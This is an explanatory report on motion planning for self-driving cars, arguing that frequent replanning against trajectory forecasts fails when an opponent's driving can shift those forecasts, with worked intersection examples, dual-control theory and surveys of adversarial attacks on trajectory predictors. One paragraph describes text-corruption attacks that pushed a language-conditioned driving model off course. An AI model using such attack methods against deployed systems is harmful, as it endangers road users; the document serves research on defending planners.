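# Why replanning against trajectory predictions is unsafe when an opponent can shift the predictions

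## Predictions, beliefs and replanning

Self-driving cars and other robots that move among people usually predict how those people will move, then plan a path that is safe as long as the prediction holds. A fraction of a second later they predict and plan again, which lets them correct predictions that have turned out wrong. Replanning gives less protection against someone who can deliberately lead the robot to predict one movement and then make a different one.

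In simulations of such encounters, *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes in how another car drove could sharply shift the robot's expectations within a short period, even with one of the best trajectory predictors of the time. Appendix C.3 therefore argues that a planner that treats each prediction as accurate and frequently replans is not safe enough, and that a robot has to account for its own future ability to learn and adapt.

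### The planning cycle

When a self-driving car is going straight through an intersection and an oncoming car is preparing to turn left across its path, the oncoming driver may yield or may turn in front of it. In this report, the self-driving car, whose safety is at issue, is the planner (robotics papers call it the "ego" agent). The oncoming car is the opponent, a term that doesn't imply hostility. Hu and colleagues simulated a version of this scene in which the predictor forecast that the opponent would yield, but the opponent turned.

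The planner cannot observe what the other driver intends, so it has to infer it from motion. In the general form of the problem given in *Closing the Loop* (2025), a motion predictor takes in the recent movements of nearby cars, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, and returns a probability distribution over the opponent's future positions. A single best-guess path would work badly at an intersection, where the average of waiting and turning is a path that hardly any driver would take. Predictors therefore typically return several distinct trajectories, each with its own probability and spread. For their intersection, Hu and colleagues used a neural network called Motion Transformer, which takes 1.1 seconds of history and returns 64 possible trajectories for the next 8 seconds. They merged overlapping trajectories and ignored any with a probability below 5%.

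The planner then searches for its own path, often by model predictive control, which Derajić (2026) describes step by step in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. The controller simulates its own motion a short way into the future and looks for the sequence of commands that scores best without entering a forbidden region. Around a moving opponent, that region comes from the prediction. The controller carries out only the first command, takes new measurements and starts again. Replanning means computing a new plan in this way at every step, from the latest state and prediction.

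Most existing driving systems predict first and plan afterwards, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The planner adapts to the forecast, but the forecast does not account for what the planner is about to do. *INTERACT* (2026) criticises this design because a car that disregards its own effect on traffic tends to drive too cautiously.

A planner updates its forecast each time it replans, but the forecast doesn't change within a single plan. Derajić's notation shows this by giving each constraint two time labels, one for the future moment when it applies and one for the moment whose information produced it. Along the plan, the first label advances while the second stays the same. For example, a plan made at noon uses noon's forecast for every second ahead. A fixed prediction is a forecast that a planner uses in this way, as if no later observation would revise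 it.

### Types and beliefs

Whether the oncoming driver means to yield is a hidden fact about the opponent. Game theorists call such a fact the opponent's type, and Hu and colleagues use the same term. A type can be a category of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, or something internal, such as a destination or whether the person is paying attention. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) adds willingness to cooperate.

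Types matter for safety because they limit what the opponent can do. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a car must work out whether a person crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. In their model, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second along the direction of crossing, forwards or back, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. Once the car has identified the person as a pedestrian, it has a much smaller area to avoid.

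The planner's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible types. A belief update turns the old belief and a new observation into a new belief. Under Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies each type's old probability by the probability that an opponent of that type would have acted as observed, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two types it is easier to work in odds, because dividing one type's result by the other's makes the rescaling cancel:

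new odds of yielding = old odds of yielding × P(observed action, if yielding) / P(observed action, if turning)

Suppose the planner gives the opponent an 80% probability of yielding and a 20% probability of turning, or odds of 4 to 1. The opponent then brakes. The planner's model gives a 0.6 probability of braking for a driver who will yield and 0.2 for one who will turn, so braking triples the odds of yielding to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the opponent had not braked, the probabilities would have been 0.4 and 0.8, and the odds would have halved to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

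The 0.6 and the 0.2 are assumptions about drivers, and a driver about to turn left also has to slow down. If the model understates how often that happens, the belief will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

A neural predictor such as Motion Transformer does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule, but its predicted trajectories and their probabilities change each time it runs on new history. Hu and colleagues count this change as a belief update too, so they can treat neural predictors and explicitly Bayesian ones in the same way.

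### Failure states and the point of no return

A failure state is one that the planner must never enter, such as a collision or a position off the road. The planner must also avoid states that make failure inevitable, such as being two metres from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed.

Derajić considers a robot driving straight at a wall. If it travels at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2a). If the robot is closer to the wall than this, no command can prevent the crash, even though it hasn't happened yet. Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state.

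In their intersection tests, Hu and colleagues limited both cars to 10 metres per second and braking to 5 metres per second squared. A car at top speed therefore needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop, so for a planner that can only brake, the point of no return is 10 metres before the paths cross. At half that speed it is 2.5 metres before, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that can no longer stop in time may still avoid a collision by swerving or accelerating through the gap, so the true point of no return depends on more than braking distance.

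The safe set is the set of states from which the planner has a strategy that avoids failure whatever admissible actions the opponent takes. The admissible actions are those that the analysis guards against at a given moment. At full speed, 6 metres before the crossing, the planner can no longer stop in time. This state is safe if the analysis assumes that the opponent will wait, but it may well lie outside the safe set if the opponent's left turn is admissible. Dropping the left turn from the admissible actions therefore enlarges the computed safe set even though the positions and speeds of the cars are the same, so a mistaken belief about a driver can lead to a mistaken judgement about safety.

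Analysts usually give the opponent an advantage within those limits. In Derajić's formulation, the opponent may react instantly to the planner's commands but may not foresee them. This is deliberately pessimistic, because a guarantee against that opponent also holds against a less informed one. The guarantee still depends on the assumed model of how obstacles move, and in Derajić's set-up the forecasts come from a separate upstream component.

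### Two senses of feedback

An open-loop controller chooses a sequence of commands in advance, while a closed-loop controller follows a rule that gives a command for whatever state the system reaches, so it can respond when the system drifts off course. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the two would behave identically if the model were exact, the state perfectly known and the world free of disturbances. Replanning provides feedback in this ordinary sense. If gravel slows the car, the next plan starts from the car's actual speed. Derajić accordingly classes model predictive control as a feedback method.

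"Closed-loop" also has a more demanding sense, which concerns information. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) uses "feedback" for control that draws on past measurements and reserves "closed-loop" for control that also anticipates future ones. A closed-loop controller in this sense works out in advance what it might observe, how informative each observation would be, and what it would then do.

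Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations show that the difference between feedback and closed-loop control can be large or negligible. A controller had two steps in which to keep a noisy system near zero, without knowing how strongly the system would respond to a push. In one setting, the best guess was that it would not respond. A feedback controller, which allowed for its present uncertainty but not for later learning, applied no push in the first step and so learned nothing for the second. Its average loss over 10,000 runs was 24.1. The closed-loop controller pushed in the first step, which revealed how the system responded, and its average loss was 18.7. In the other six settings, the feedback controller's ordinary pushes also revealed something about the response, and it did slightly better than the closed-loop controller, which only approximated the ideal. An approximate controller that anticipates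 learning therefore does not always perform better. The unknown in these tests was also a constant in an equation, so they don't cover a driver who may want to be misread.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a simple case to distinguish replanning from this kind of anticipation. A short route leads to two passages, and an obstacle blocks one of them. A planner that compares only fixed sequences considers "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right". If each passage is equally likely to be blocked, each plan fails half the time, and a longer route may look better. A planner that can also consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open" has a plan that works every time. Rerunning the simpler planner after every observation does not give it that option, because it still scores only fixed sequences when it chooses whether to enter.

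Planning is open-loop in information when it ignores how future observations will change the planner's belief, even if it reacts promptly to the physical state. It is closed-loop in information when the choice of present actions accounts for those changes and for the later actions that will depend on them.

At the intersection, the planner might slow to 6 metres per second while still some way back. At that speed it needs only 3.6 metres to stop, and the opponent's next movements may show whether it is turning. Planning that is closed-loop in information can count the benefit of keeping both options open until then. Planning that is open-loop in information does not account for what the planner will observe, so it may treat the slower approach as little more than lost time.

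Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that every provably safe scheme for human–robot interaction up to then treated the model of the human as fixed over the whole period it analysed. In 2026 Hu said the same of conventional safety filters, programs that check a robot's intended action and override it if it would lead to danger. This simplification usually makes the robot too cautious, because a robot that plans as if it will learn nothing more has to guard against everything it is currently unsure of. Hu and colleagues warned that in extreme cases it can instead lead to a catastrophic failure. Their alternative tracks the belief alongside positions and speeds, as does *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026).

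### Who is learning about whom

The planner updates its beliefs about the opponent over the seconds of a single encounter, but the opponent may also be learning about the planner over many encounters. A commuter who meets the same self-driving cars every morning may notice that they brake whenever someone noses out into the intersection, and may start nosing out.

The claim in *Deception Game* is about the planner's learning. Hu and colleagues trained their simulated opponent before the tests, and it learned nothing further during them. Its inputs included the planner's predictions and their probabilities as well as the cars' positions and speeds, so it started with information that a real driver would have to discover. This is a reasonable choice for a worst-case analysis, because a guarantee against such an opponent also covers less informed drivers as long as they keep to the admissible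 actions.

The planner's model can also become inaccurate when drivers adapt to the planner. The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 for braking described drivers who had not yet learned what the planner infers from braking. If drivers who mean to turn learn that braking makes the self-driving car commit to the crossing or hold back, they may brake more or less often, and the old ratio no longer describes them. The full argument against relying on replanning therefore has to include drivers' learning as well as the planner's, because a planner that correctly predicts every change in its own belief can still go wrong if it assumes that drivers' habits are fixed.

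## Why frequent replanning does not repair a fixed prediction

Frequent replanning quickly replaces a mistaken prediction, but it does not help when the correction arrives too late for the planner to use. An opponent whose movements are inputs to the forecast has some control over that timing.

### A crossing in half-second steps

In this invented example, a self-driving car, the planner, approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second, its top speed. An oncoming car, the opponent, may turn left in front of it. The two paths overlap in a conflict zone that starts 30 metres ahead and is 5 metres long. The planner can brake at 5 metres per second squared, has no room to swerve, and replans every half second. If the opponent turns, it will block the zone for several seconds, starting at the third second, so the planner will have to stop before the zone.

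The planner starts with a 0.30 probability that the opponent will turn and 0.70 that it will yield. It is a most-likely-type planner, so it guards only against the type that currently has the highest probability. As long as that type is yielding, the planner predicts that the zone will be clear and does not slow down.

For two seconds, the opponent moves in a way that is equally likely whether it will yield or turn. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds by one, so the planner's belief does not change.

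| Time (s) | Distance to zone (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Probability of turning | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | hold speed |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.30 | hold speed |
| 1.0 | 20 | 10 | 0.30 | hold speed |
| 1.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.30 | hold speed |
| 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | hold speed |
| 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | brake fully |

At 2.5 seconds the opponent makes a movement that is 20 times as likely from a turning driver as from a yielding one. This raises the odds of turning from 3 to 7 to 60 to 7, a probability of about 0.90. The planner now forecasts the turn correctly and chooses its best available response, braking as hard as it can. It has only 5 metres left before the zone, so it enters at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 5), or about 7.1 metres per second. If nothing were in the way, it would cross the whole zone before stopping at the far edge.

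The last plan was right, but the planner had lost its chance half a second earlier, at 10 metres. It could still have stopped exactly at the edge then, but had no reason to, given its forecast. Replanning more often would not have changed this, because it only shortens the delay between the evidence and the response, and here the planner responded as soon as the evidence appeared. To be able to stop from 5 metres away, the car would have had to slow to 7.1 metres per second or less before it got there, while the forecast was still favourable.

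This can happen even when the opponent is not hostile. Suppose three in ten drivers at this intersection turn and give no sign of it until late. The planner's estimate of 0.30 is then accurate for the first two seconds, but the planner still drives into a blocked zone in three out of ten encounters. A hostile driver can make things worse by behaving ambiguously more often than ordinary drivers and by choosing the worst moment to stop.

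In the intersection simulation by Hu and colleagues, one planner recomputed its path at every step from a fresh Motion Transformer forecast but still collided when the opponent suddenly turned left. This single illustrated run shows that such a failure can happen with a modern predictor, but not how often.

### What replanning leaves out

Replanning is more demanding than making one plan from a single forecast and carrying it out to the end, but less demanding than choosing a policy, a rule that gives a command for every combination of physical state and belief. In the table below, xₙ is the physical state at moment n, uₙ is the planner's command, bₙ is its belief and yₙ is what it observes. O(n, k) is the region that a forecast made at moment k marks as off limits at moment n.

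| | One plan, one forecast | Replanning | Policy over state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner chooses | the commands u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, once | the commands from uₖ onwards, afresh at every step k | rules πₙ, which give the command uₙ = πₙ(xₙ, bₙ) |
| What it must avoid at moment n | O(n, 0) | O(n, k) | every failure state |
| The belief during the calculation | stays at b₀ | stays at bₖ | changes by the belief update, bₙ₊₁ = g(bₙ, yₙ₊₁) |
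| What it does after the first command | continues with the plan | observes, forecasts and solves again | applies the rule for the new state and belief |

Replanning advances k, but each round uses the same form of calculation as a single plan. The region O(n, k) doesn't depend on what the opponent will do between moments k and n, or on what the planner would infer from it. Suppose two plans are acceptable under the present forecast, but only one would leave the car able to stop if the forecast changed. The calculation doesn't account for that ability, so if the plan without it is a second faster, the planner will choose that plan.

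*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) formulates the policy version for robots that share a road with people. The belief update is one of the problem's constraints, alongside the equations of motion, and each command depends on a belief the robot does not yet hold. The robot minimises its average cost against a person who behaves according to a probabilistic model. A safety analysis against a deceptive opponent keeps the same structure but replaces the average with the worst case.

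A problem with two commands and one observation between them shows where the omission matters. Let C(u₀, u₁, y) be the total cost of issuing command u₀, observing y and then issuing u₁, and let E be the average over the possible values of y.

A replanner that averages over its uncertainty chooses u₀ to minimise: min over u₁ of E[C(u₀, u₁, y)]

A planner that chooses a policy picks u₀ to minimise: E[min over u₁ of C(u₀, u₁, y)]

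Once y has arrived, both planners choose the best u₁ for it. They differ in the first command because the replanner evaluates each u₀ as if it had to choose u₁ before seeing y. Choosing u₁ after seeing y never gives a higher expected cost than choosing it before, so the replanner overestimates the cost of any u₀ that would let it make good use of y.

A most-likely-type planner makes a different mistake. It treats the most probable y as certain instead of averaging over y, so it can underestimate the risk of a first move that is excellent if the guess is right but disastrous if it is wrong, as it did at 10 metres in the crossing.

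### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument against relying on replanning has four premises.

1. The forecast depends on what the planner has observed.
2. The opponent's movements make up part of what the planner has observed.
3. The planner takes more risk when the forecast is favourable.
4. In some states, the planner can no longer avoid failure if the opponent then acts against the forecast.

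If all four hold, an opponent can move in a way that produces a favourable forecast, wait for the planner to enter one of these states, and then do what was forecast to be unlikely. Even if the next forecast is perfect, the planner has no safe plan left.

The conclusion also holds only while the opponent is physically able to act against the forecast. Suppose an oncoming car is stopped 40 metres from the conflict zone and can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. It needs more than 5 seconds to reach the zone. A planner 10 metres from the zone at full speed will be well clear by then, so its favourable forecast depends on what the other car can do, and a change of intention will not make it wrong. The argument applies to forecasts that depend on what the opponent probably intends.

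The first premise does not hold for a planner that ignores the evidence. A worst-case planner guards against every type at all times, so nothing the opponent does can make it less cautious. But it is then just as cautious with a driver who has clearly stopped to let it pass as with one who is edging into the intersection.

Without the second premise, nobody controls the uncertainty the planner faces. For example, when a rock falls onto the road does not depend on how close the car is. The planner can still fail, as it did with the honest late turners at the crossing, but its designers can estimate how often from past data, and failures do not become more frequent because someone has learned how the planner works. Once an opponent can choose its movements to influence the forecast, the failure rate in past data no longer bounds the future rate.

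Without the third premise, a planner uses predictions for comfort and efficiency but never for safety. It might choose its lane by predicting which one will move faster, while keeping to speeds from which it could stop even if the prediction were wrong. A misleading opponent could then slow it down but could not draw it into danger. Many planners cannot do this everywhere, since much of a prediction's value comes from letting the planner use space it would otherwise have to keep clear.

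The fourth premise fails for slow machines. A warehouse robot that moves at half a metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within 13 centimetres. A late correction is good enough if the robot starts braking more than 13 centimetres away and is harmless once it stops. Most of the danger in the crossing comes from the 10 metres that a car needs to stop.

### When replanning is enough

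Control engineers have studied the conditions under which a replanner never runs out of acceptable plans, a property they call recursive feasibility. *SANDO* (2026), which presents a trajectory planner for unknown environments with moving obstacles, defines it to mean that if an acceptable trajectory exists at one replanning step, one will also exist at the next. In the crossing, this property failed between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds.

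Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* that many planners compute a new path when the old one becomes blocked, but few can guarantee that a new path always exists. They prove this guarantee for model predictive control under two main conditions. The first is that new information never makes the constraints on the old plan stricter. The second is that every plan ends in a set of states that the vehicle can remain in indefinitely and that are safe under any forecast. For a car, this might mean standing still in a suitable place.

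The proof relies on a fallback plan. Suppose the planner has an acceptable plan that ends with the car stopped. After one step, it can delete the command it has just carried out, keep the rest, and add "remain stopped" at the end. If the new forecast allows everything the old one did, this modified plan is still acceptable, so the planner can use it if it finds nothing better. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

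Forecasts satisfy the first condition if they contain every position that the other person could reach. A pedestrian who walks away from the kerb at 1 to 2 metres per second will be 3 to 6 metres from it after three seconds. If the pedestrian has gone 1.5 metres after the first second, the forecast for the three-second mark narrows to between 3.5 and 5.5 metres, which lies inside the old range. A forecast of the most likely behaviour can move outside its old range. If the forecast is based on a walking speed of about 1 metre per second, it puts the pedestrian close to 3 metres from the kerb at the three-second mark. If the pedestrian then covers 2 metres in the first second, the planner may revise that forecast to about 6 metres, where the earlier plan may have put the car.

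The crossing planner's forecast changed in this second way. While the planner predicted that the opponent would yield, the forbidden region did not include the conflict zone. At 2.5 seconds the region began to include the zone, and the plan that had been acceptable half a second earlier became unacceptable.

Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, simulated a planner that violates the first condition. A car drove along a straight road towards a crossing where a wall hid a pedestrian. It replanned every 0.05 seconds, looked 5 seconds ahead and could brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its forecast covered only the people its sensors could detect, so it planned to drive straight through. The pedestrian came into view after about 1.5 seconds. The car braked fully but still hit the pedestrian, and it was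 still moving at about 3 metres per second some time after the impact.

In a second run, the same controller planned for the possibility that someone might step out from behind the wall at any moment. It approached more slowly, detected the pedestrian in time and gave way. When nobody appeared, it slowed down but did not have to stop, because more of the area behind the wall became visible as it approached. The comparison isolates the timing part of the argument, since both runs used the same controller and replanning rate and differed in whether the forecast could suddenly grow. It does not test an opponent who manipulates the forecast, because the pedestrian deceived nobody. The researchers also ran the cautious version on a full-size Volvo on a closed track with simulated pedestrians, and each round of planning took at most 40 milliseconds.

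The colliding car's planner always returned a plan because it treated the forecast as a soft constraint, which it could violate for a penalty. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) also uses soft constraints for predicted obstacles, in a navigation system for robots that balance on a ball. Soft constraints prevent the planner from failing to produce a command, which would itself be dangerous, but they also mean that getting a new plan at every step is no evidence that the plan is safe.

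Ending a plan in a stop is also safe only under assumptions about how others move. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection to avoid one driver may be in another's way. Batkovic and colleagues note that a pedestrian could walk into a parked car, and their guarantee assumes that this will not happen. An obstacle may also move into the place where a robot has stopped. *SANDO* lists this among the reasons its planner has no formal guarantee, though the planner often found a new trajectory in time in simulation and on hardware. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) keeps a safe trajectory in reserve at every step and proves recursive feasibility on the assumption that the surrounding vehicles obey the traffic rules.

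Some guarantees assume that the forecast will not change too sharply. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) requires that a moving obstacle not come much closer to the robot than the previous forecast predicted. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) deals with obstacles hidden from view. Each new forecast may abruptly change the set of states from which the robot can recover, so the paper requires the robot to be inside the new set whenever the forecast changes. These requirements are sensible in a proof, but a deceptive opponent would aim to violate them, and the proofs do not prevent it.

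In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) keep the old plan acceptable in another way. They use past data to draw a region around each forecast, large enough that all the regions drawn during a mission contain the agents' true positions with a chosen probability. Since the old and new regions are then both valid, the robot needs to respect only one of them, and a plan that respected the old region can always continue. The method assumes that the robot's position doesn't affect how the other agents move. An opponent who waits to turn until the planner is within 10 metres breaks that assumption. If the old region had left the conflict zone clear, the rule would still accept a path through the zone after the turn had become visible.

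A replanner that starts with an acceptable plan is therefore safe against a manipulative opponent if its forecasts cover everything the opponent can do, and so can only shrink, and if every plan ends in a safe stop. Both conditions limit what the planner can do even before there is evidence of danger. With forecasts this broad, the forbidden region may grow to cover the whole road a few seconds ahead, and Batkovic and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper that the safest course may then be to stop. To keep their pedestrian forecasts useful, they assume that people stay close to pavements and crossings, an assumption they describe as somewhat strict.

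### Dual control

Control theorists identified the underlying problem long before self-driving cars. Feldbaum introduced the theory of dual control in the early 1960s, according to *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023). "Dual" refers to the two effects of a command when the controller does not fully understand the system. The command moves the system, and the response gives the controller information to use later. Feldbaum called the deliberate use of commands to gain information "probing".

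Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study about the smallest system in which both effects appear. The controller chooses an input u and observes y = θu + noise, where θ is an unknown number. If P is the variance of its estimate of θ and the noise has variance 1, the variance after the observation is

new P = P / (1 + P u²)

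If the variance P starts at 1, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. If the ideal input is proportional to θ and the controller's best guess is θ = 0, the input that looks best for the present is 0, the only input that yields no information. Bar-Shalom and Tse's feedback controller missed information in the same way when it applied no push in the first of its two steps.

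Acting as if the current best estimate were correct is called certainty equivalence. It is the simplest way to handle uncertainty, and it is optimal when the system responds linearly, the noise follows a normal distribution and the penalty grows with the square of the error. A condition from Bar-Shalom and Tse explains why. For the kind of system and penalty they considered, certainty equivalence is optimal if the controller's past commands do not affect the distribution of its estimation error. The controller then learns the same amount whatever it does, so it gains nothing by probing.

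Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued that certainty equivalence could be optimal only under their condition. Wang and colleagues report that Derpich and Yüksel later found a subtle error in this argument and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues add a case in which a command changes how much the controller learns, but the best-estimate command is still optimal for that decision because the expected future cost does not depend on the command.

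Open-loop feedback control lies between certainty equivalence and full dual control. The controller allows for its present uncertainty and replans after every command, but each plan ignores the information that later observations will provide, as in the first of the two formulas given earlier. Hu and Fisac wrote in 2022 that most planning methods for robots among people were "passively adaptive". Such planners update their beliefs as evidence comes in but do not account for future evidence when choosing actions.

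The old theorem gives little reason to think that a self-driving car can safely act on its best estimate, even where the car cannot influence what it learns. Suppose that the turn in the crossing would have become visible at 2.5 seconds however the planner drove. The planner's commands would then have had no effect on its information, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires a cost that rises smoothly with the error, and the cost of a collision does not. Acting on the best estimate would still have led to a collision, because the planner's speed affected whether it could use what it learned at 2.5 seconds.

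In real traffic, the car's movements usually also affect what information it gets. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition fails whenever commands affect the accuracy of the estimate, however they do so. A car that edges round a parked van sees more of the road, and a car that slows down may prompt the other driver to go, which reveals what that driver intended.

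In the classical problems, the unknown quantity was usually a number or a source of noise. An opponent, unlike either of these, may have a stake in what the controller believes, and the planner's problem then becomes a game rather than an optimisation. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* traces the game-theoretic treatment of dual control to Krasovskii and Kurzhanskii, and notes that mature methods came much later than Feldbaum's papers.

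### Rashness and needless caution

A planner that ignores its own future learning can be too bold or too cautious, depending on how it handles the uncertainty that it treats as permanent. The most-likely-type planner at the crossing discarded the less probable type and drove as if the opponent could not turn out to be that type. A planner that considers every type assumes that it will never rule any out, so it prepares for dangers that the next second of observation would probably eliminate.

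Nuijten and de Vries built a maze in which the cautious error is easy to calculate. The agent's goal is in one of two places, and it does not know which. It can visit a cue that reveals the answer, but when it leaves the cue it lands at random on one of five positions arranged in a ring. Ending at the goal earns 1 point and ending elsewhere on the ring costs 1 point. The agent can also retire to a safe position that earns 0.33 points and that it can never leave. (A further control sets how reliably the agent can move around the ring. These figures assume that it is at its most reliable setting.)

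A planner that scores only fixed sequences of moves undervalues the cue. After the agent leaves the cue, any prearranged move is equally likely to end on each of the five positions, so the agent has a one-in-five chance of success and an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Skipping the cue and guessing between the two possible goals has an expected score of 0, so the planner ranks retiring for 0.33 highest. If the planner could also evaluate the plan "visit the cue, see where I land, then move to the goal", it would give that plan an expected score of 1.

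Replanning does not help the first planner. If it went to the cue, it would learn where the goal was and where it had landed, and it would find the right move the next time it planned. But it never goes, because it compares −0.6 with 0.33 at its first choice and retires, after which it makes no more choices. In the paper's experiments, methods that did not let later actions depend on later states could not use information to succeed reliably.

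In both the maze and the crossing, the planner takes a step it cannot take back because its calculation leaves out what it is about to learn. At the crossing that step leads into danger, while in the maze it leads to a safe but poor result. Changing the probability threshold for guarding against a type only exchanges one error for the other. If the crossing planner guarded against any type with a probability above 0.20, it would start braking at 10 metres and stop in time for the three drivers in ten who turn, but it would also brake for the seven who were about to let it through.

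## How an opponent's movements change a prediction

In the half-second crossing, the opponent misled the planner by hiding its intentions until it was too late to stop. An opponent can also mislead a planner by moving as a driver with different intentions would. Researchers have altered the paths of recorded cars to measure how far such movements can shift a prediction, and have trained simulated opponents to deceive a planner.

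### From a small movement to a new plan

In the intersection tests by Hu and colleagues, Motion Transformer forecast 8 seconds of motion from 1.1 seconds of observation. A car drifting sideways within its lane at half a metre per second moves 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds. Extending that motion in a straight line would put the car 4 metres to the side after 8 seconds, which is more than the width of a typical urban lane. A neural predictor also uses the road layout and patterns learned from ordinary driving, so it may treat the drift as careless steering, but it must distinguish that from a lane change based on about half a metre of observed movement.

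The short window also lets an opponent replace the evidence quickly, because the predictor receives only the last 1.1 seconds of the opponent's movement. If a driver edges forward for ten seconds and then holds back for just over one second, the only trace of the edging left in the predictor's inputs is the car's present position.

New evidence changes the probabilities of the predicted trajectories as well as their shapes. Suppose a left turn across the planner's path has a probability of 6%, and the opponent brakes slightly, which lowers it to 4%. The 5% cut-off in the intersection tests would then remove the turn, and the forbidden region would no longer include the conflict zone. This drop of two percentage points could change the best acceptable plan from slowing down to holding speed.

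An opponent can repeat such changes. Hu and colleagues calculated the acceleration and steering needed to follow each predicted trajectory, and let the opponent deviate from them by up to 2 metres per second squared and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Half a second at the acceleration limit changes the car's speed by 1 metre per second, a difference of 8 metres by the end of an 8-second forecast. The next forecast starts from the new speed, and the opponent gets the same margin around the new trajectories. In a close-up of one encounter, the trained opponent kept shifting the forecasts until it could intercept the planner, without ever exceeding the limits. This example shows that a sharp shift is possible, but not how large shifts typically are.

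### Misleading by driving and tampering with data

An attacker could also change a forecast by interfering with a car's sensors or with the messages it receives from other vehicles. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of altered inputs on two neural predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, using recorded traffic. The predictors were sensitive almost entirely to the other car's latest position and velocity, because both build their forecasts outwards from that state. But the alterations to position in this comparison were as large as 40 metres, and no driver can move a car that far between two measurements. Changing the map image too slightly for anyone to notice also raised the prediction error, and that attack doesn't depend on how the other car drives.

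*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model that takes in camera images and written instructions, writes out its reasoning and produces a path for the car. In a simulator where the model's driving affected what it saw next, the attacks pushed the car off course in 72% of runs with the first version and 48% with the second. The attacks corrupted only the text, using odd capitals, scrambled words and misspellings. No other car drove misleadingly, so these percentages don't measure how Alpamayo would respond to one that did.

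An opponent can mislead a planner through its driving alone, without access to the planner's sensors, maps or instructions. It may follow a physically possible path computed in advance to produce a wrong forecast, or a policy trained to mislead the planner over a whole encounter. Such a policy chooses each movement in response to the planner's actions. In both cases, the forecast is wrong even though the planner's data are accurate.

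### Misleading paths in recorded traffic

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) made the first measurements of misleading paths in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They took a recorded car's path and searched for a similar one that would make the forecast as wrong as possible. The new path had to stay within 1 metre of the original, and its speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of the average in the recordings. They tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. The scenes were recordings, so no self-driving car responded to the altered path.

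The average prediction error rose by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane's width in the direction the attacker wanted, which the researchers considered enough to change a self-driving car's decision. Even paths that stayed within 20 centimetres of the original raised the average error by 86% on Apolloscape, a set of urban traffic recordings.

A planner that replans makes many forecasts, and misleading all of them is harder than misleading one. When Zhang and colleagues required the same path to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the share of Apolloscape attacks that shifted the forecast by more than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%. Replanning therefore offers some protection against a path fixed in advance, because a movement that distorts one forecast may make the next one more accurate.

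In one of the remaining attacks, a car beside the self-driving car went straight ahead but wavered by up to half a metre, and the predictor forecast a lane change. Under the published planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, the planner would have braked at 12 metres per second squared, which exceeds its normal limit and risks a rear-end collision. In another, the opponent really was changing lanes, but its altered path delayed the correct prediction by 2.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 25 metres in that time, two and a half times the distance it needs to stop.

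Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, tried to produce a particular wrong forecast. This could matter more to an attacker than the size of the error, since a very wrong forecast may point somewhere harmless. Their target paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the car's real future path, depending on the predictor and dataset. After the attack, the forecasts were on average 0.03 to 0.28 metres from the targets, with later positions weighted more heavily. Random disturbances of the original path left the forecasts 1 metre or more from the targets, so the attack depended on choosing the right movements. The tests used recorded traffic and did not include a planner.

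To use Tan and colleagues' method, an attacker had to know the whole network. The search took about 13 to 162 seconds per path, too long for someone already in traffic. A shorter search took 4 to 39 seconds but was less precise. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare a library of paths beforehand. The attack failed if the target required a speed very different from the car's own, unless the researchers relaxed the physical limits.

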